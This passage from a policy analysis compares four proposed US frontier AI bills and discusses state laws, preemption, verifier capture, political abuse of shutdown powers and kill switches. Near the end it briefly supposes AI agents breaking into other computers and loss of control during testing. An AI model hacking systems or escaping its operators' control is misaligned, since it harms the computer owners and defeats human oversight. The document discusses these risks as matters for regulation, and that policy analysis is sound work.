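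The newest of the four is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on September 18. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so it could assess whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review would be broader than the hacking tests in the June executive order, and the NSA would need other agencies' help to assess risks from pathogens. Because the review is tied to release, it would also miss models that a company kept for internal use.

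| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce | Homeland Security | Energy | NSA |
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations, with added duties for bigger companies | Computing cost above $100 million and $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 10^26 operations | The most powerful models |
| Trigger for action | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident | Being a covered developer | A planned release |
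| When it applies | Training, internal use and release | After the incident | Before and during deployment | Before release |
| Main power | Suspend or restrict a model | Throttle or shut down a system | Require testing | Require access for review |

The two bills that allow shutdown orders could conflict if both passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law could authorize such restrictions only if it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might then have authority over an incident that killed ten people but not over an imminent threat to thousands.

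None of the four has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on July 23. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, but no vote appears to have followed. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Each of the four had sponsors from both parties, which should make it easier to revive. A new version would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

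Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. They discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and that their draft would override state AI laws. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

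### State laws and preemption

Three states have enacted laws that regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on safety plans but a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Mills reports that Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which requires outside audits and imposes disclosure duties starting in January 2027.

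These laws let officials see more of what developers do, but none requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. Under SB 53, California can penalize a company for hiding an incident but cannot suspend the model involved.

The FRONTIER Act follows SB 53 closely, including its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, but would override much of that law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning the disclosure, auditing or reporting of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws Section 9 targets. California might argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the ban covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them. States could still regulate AI users, protect children and apply general laws. Their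 attorneys general could also receive federal incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

Supporters want one national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes the goal as avoiding a patchwork of state regulations. Different deadlines for reporting the same incident waste a company's time, and fifty different audits could waste much more. But the current burden is modest, because the three laws cover similar companies and require similar documents. A developer could normally satisfy all of them by following the strictest rule.

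A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked senators to make federal law a floor that states could exceed. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), also asks that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition's argument for state experiments is strong, since Congress is now copying one. Its case is weaker if the choice is between state disclosure laws and a federal law that lets Commerce stop a dangerous model, because a Commerce order would protect people in every state.

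The timing of the FRONTIER Act is harder to defend. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would then have a year to publish federal frameworks, and the first verifier might start work even later. California's rules could disappear months before anything replaced them. Congress could close this gap with one sentence keeping each state rule in force until the matching federal rule took effect. The ban also has no end date, whereas the June draft's ban covered more kinds of state law but would have ended after three years.

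Attempts to preempt state AI laws have repeatedly failed in Congress. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and another attempt failed later that year. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The November election results make a compromise more likely, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote and can ask for stronger federal duties in return for preemption.

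### Are the definitions premature?

All four bills have to say which models are dangerous enough to regulate, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that. A threshold of 10^26 operations is flawed because developers keep getting better results from the same computing power, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out about California's vetoed bill. The FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse. It tells Commerce to consider efficiency improvements when reviewing the threshold but only allows Commerce to raise it, even though better efficiency is a reason to lower it.

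Another gap arises during training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company might argue that a model two-thirds of the way to that threshold is not yet a frontier model, even if tests already show that it can design a pathogen.

These faults are reasons to write the definitions differently and let an agency revise them. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to update the act's main definitions every year. Congress could let Commerce move the FRONTIER Act's threshold in either direction and add any model that had shown a specified dangerous ability in testing. As Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers might then try to avoid coverage by not looking for such abilities. Requiring the tests and also applying the computing threshold would prevent this. Waiting for perfect definitions would leave in place the current system,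 under which Commerce chose its targets in June without publishing a definition.

### Capture by industry

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay the verifier that judges it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI verifier with few possible clients might be even more afraid of losing one. The verifier would also propose its own testing methods to the Commerce Department. Many of the people qualified to run the tests have worked for developers or may want to.

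The bill has some good protections. Verifiers must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Commerce can also order an extra assessment at any time.

Immunity from lawsuits weakens these incentives. If a licensed verifier carelessly approved a model that then caused a pandemic, victims could sue it only for willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no nonprofit could insure itself against a million deaths. But the immunity could have covered only damages above a fixed amount, so that a careless verifier would still be liable up to that amount. Congress could also direct Commerce to assign verifiers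 and pay them from developer fees, so that a company could not punish a critical report by hiring a different verifier.

### Political abuse

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce, a political appointee, stop a model. The secretary must consult a new undersecretary for AI security, but appoints that undersecretary and can overrule them. The secretary may also choose the officer who hears a developer's challenge. A president who wanted to hurt a company before an election could have its main product suspended for up to 45 days. The bill requires Commerce to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

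The FRONTIER Act should be compared with the powers a president already has. In 2026 the administration shut off Anthropic's models with an unexplained letter and, in a separate dispute, tried to make military contractors cut all ties with the company. The Act would require reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress, and its exclusivity clause would make some improvised measures unlawful. It would limit a hostile administration in some ways, but it would also give that administration a much clearer power to stop a model.

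Letting a judge review a provisional order within about a week would be the most useful change. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to this by giving a company 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, giving the department five days to answer, and letting the company challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force while the department reconsiders, so judicial review need not leave the public unprotected.

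### Kill switches as a security weakness

A switch for turning off a widely used model is an attractive target. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, compares the proposal with an encryption chip the NSA developed in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read private communications, and researchers soon found a flaw in it. The article argues that banks, power grids and water systems may come to depend on AI agents, so Congress would be building a point of failure into all of them. Foreign governments might also avoid American models that the US government could order offline.

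The comparison with the chip is weak, as the article partly concedes. The chip gave the government its own access to other people's messages, while the bill only lets the government tell a developer to use its controls, without giving the government access to them. Companies that run models on their own servers already have such controls, and Anthropic used its own to disable Fable 5 within hours. An attacker who stole an administrator's password could already disable a model the same way.

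The concern about dependence is more serious. If hospitals used a model to manage drug orders, a sudden shutdown could kill people. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and lists slower responses and backup systems among the measures the department might require. The bill should also make developers test the shutdown procedure with their most important customers, because the procedure provides little protection if it is too dangerous to use. The concern about foreign customers is reasonable too, though the June shutdown already showed them that they can lose access.

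### Amending old statutes instead

A new regime could duplicate rules that developers already follow. The same theft of weights might require reports to Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, to CISA under its pending rule, and to investors under securities law. Congress could avoid much of this by accepting one report for every purpose. It could also leave the old agencies in charge and repair the weakest words in their statutes:

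- Section 5(n) of the FTC Act could state that a small chance of mass death counts as likely injury.
- The weapons bans could let a judge block the release of a dangerous model without proof that the developer knew it was helping someone, while keeping that requirement for prison sentences.
- The Defense Production Act could expressly require developers to report test results, in a section that does not expire.
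- The cyber incident reporting law could name AI developers and cover any theft of frontier weights.
- The hacking law could make a company liable if it carelessly let its AI agents break into someone else's computers.

One advantage of this approach is that the agencies already have lawyers, investigators and relationships with the courts. Congress could also pass each change separately, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. Explicit wording would answer most objections under the major questions doctrine. If one agency refused to act, another still could.

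The amendment to the weapons bans might add the most to current law while requiring the fewest new words. If a developer's staff found during training that their model could design a pathogen, and the amended ban also covered continuing to train it, the attorney general could ask a judge to stop the work that day. But someone would first have to tell the attorney general what the tests had shown, so the amendment would also depend on a reporting duty.

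Loss of control is much harder to cover by amending an old law. A broader hacking statute would make OpenAI more careful, but it would still apply only after the company's AI agents had broken into someone's computers. To require secure test environments before testing begins, Congress would have to give some agency the power to set standards, inspect the environments and halt tests that did not meet the standards. None of the old statutes creates an agency with that job, so adding these powers would amount to creating a new regulatory regime.
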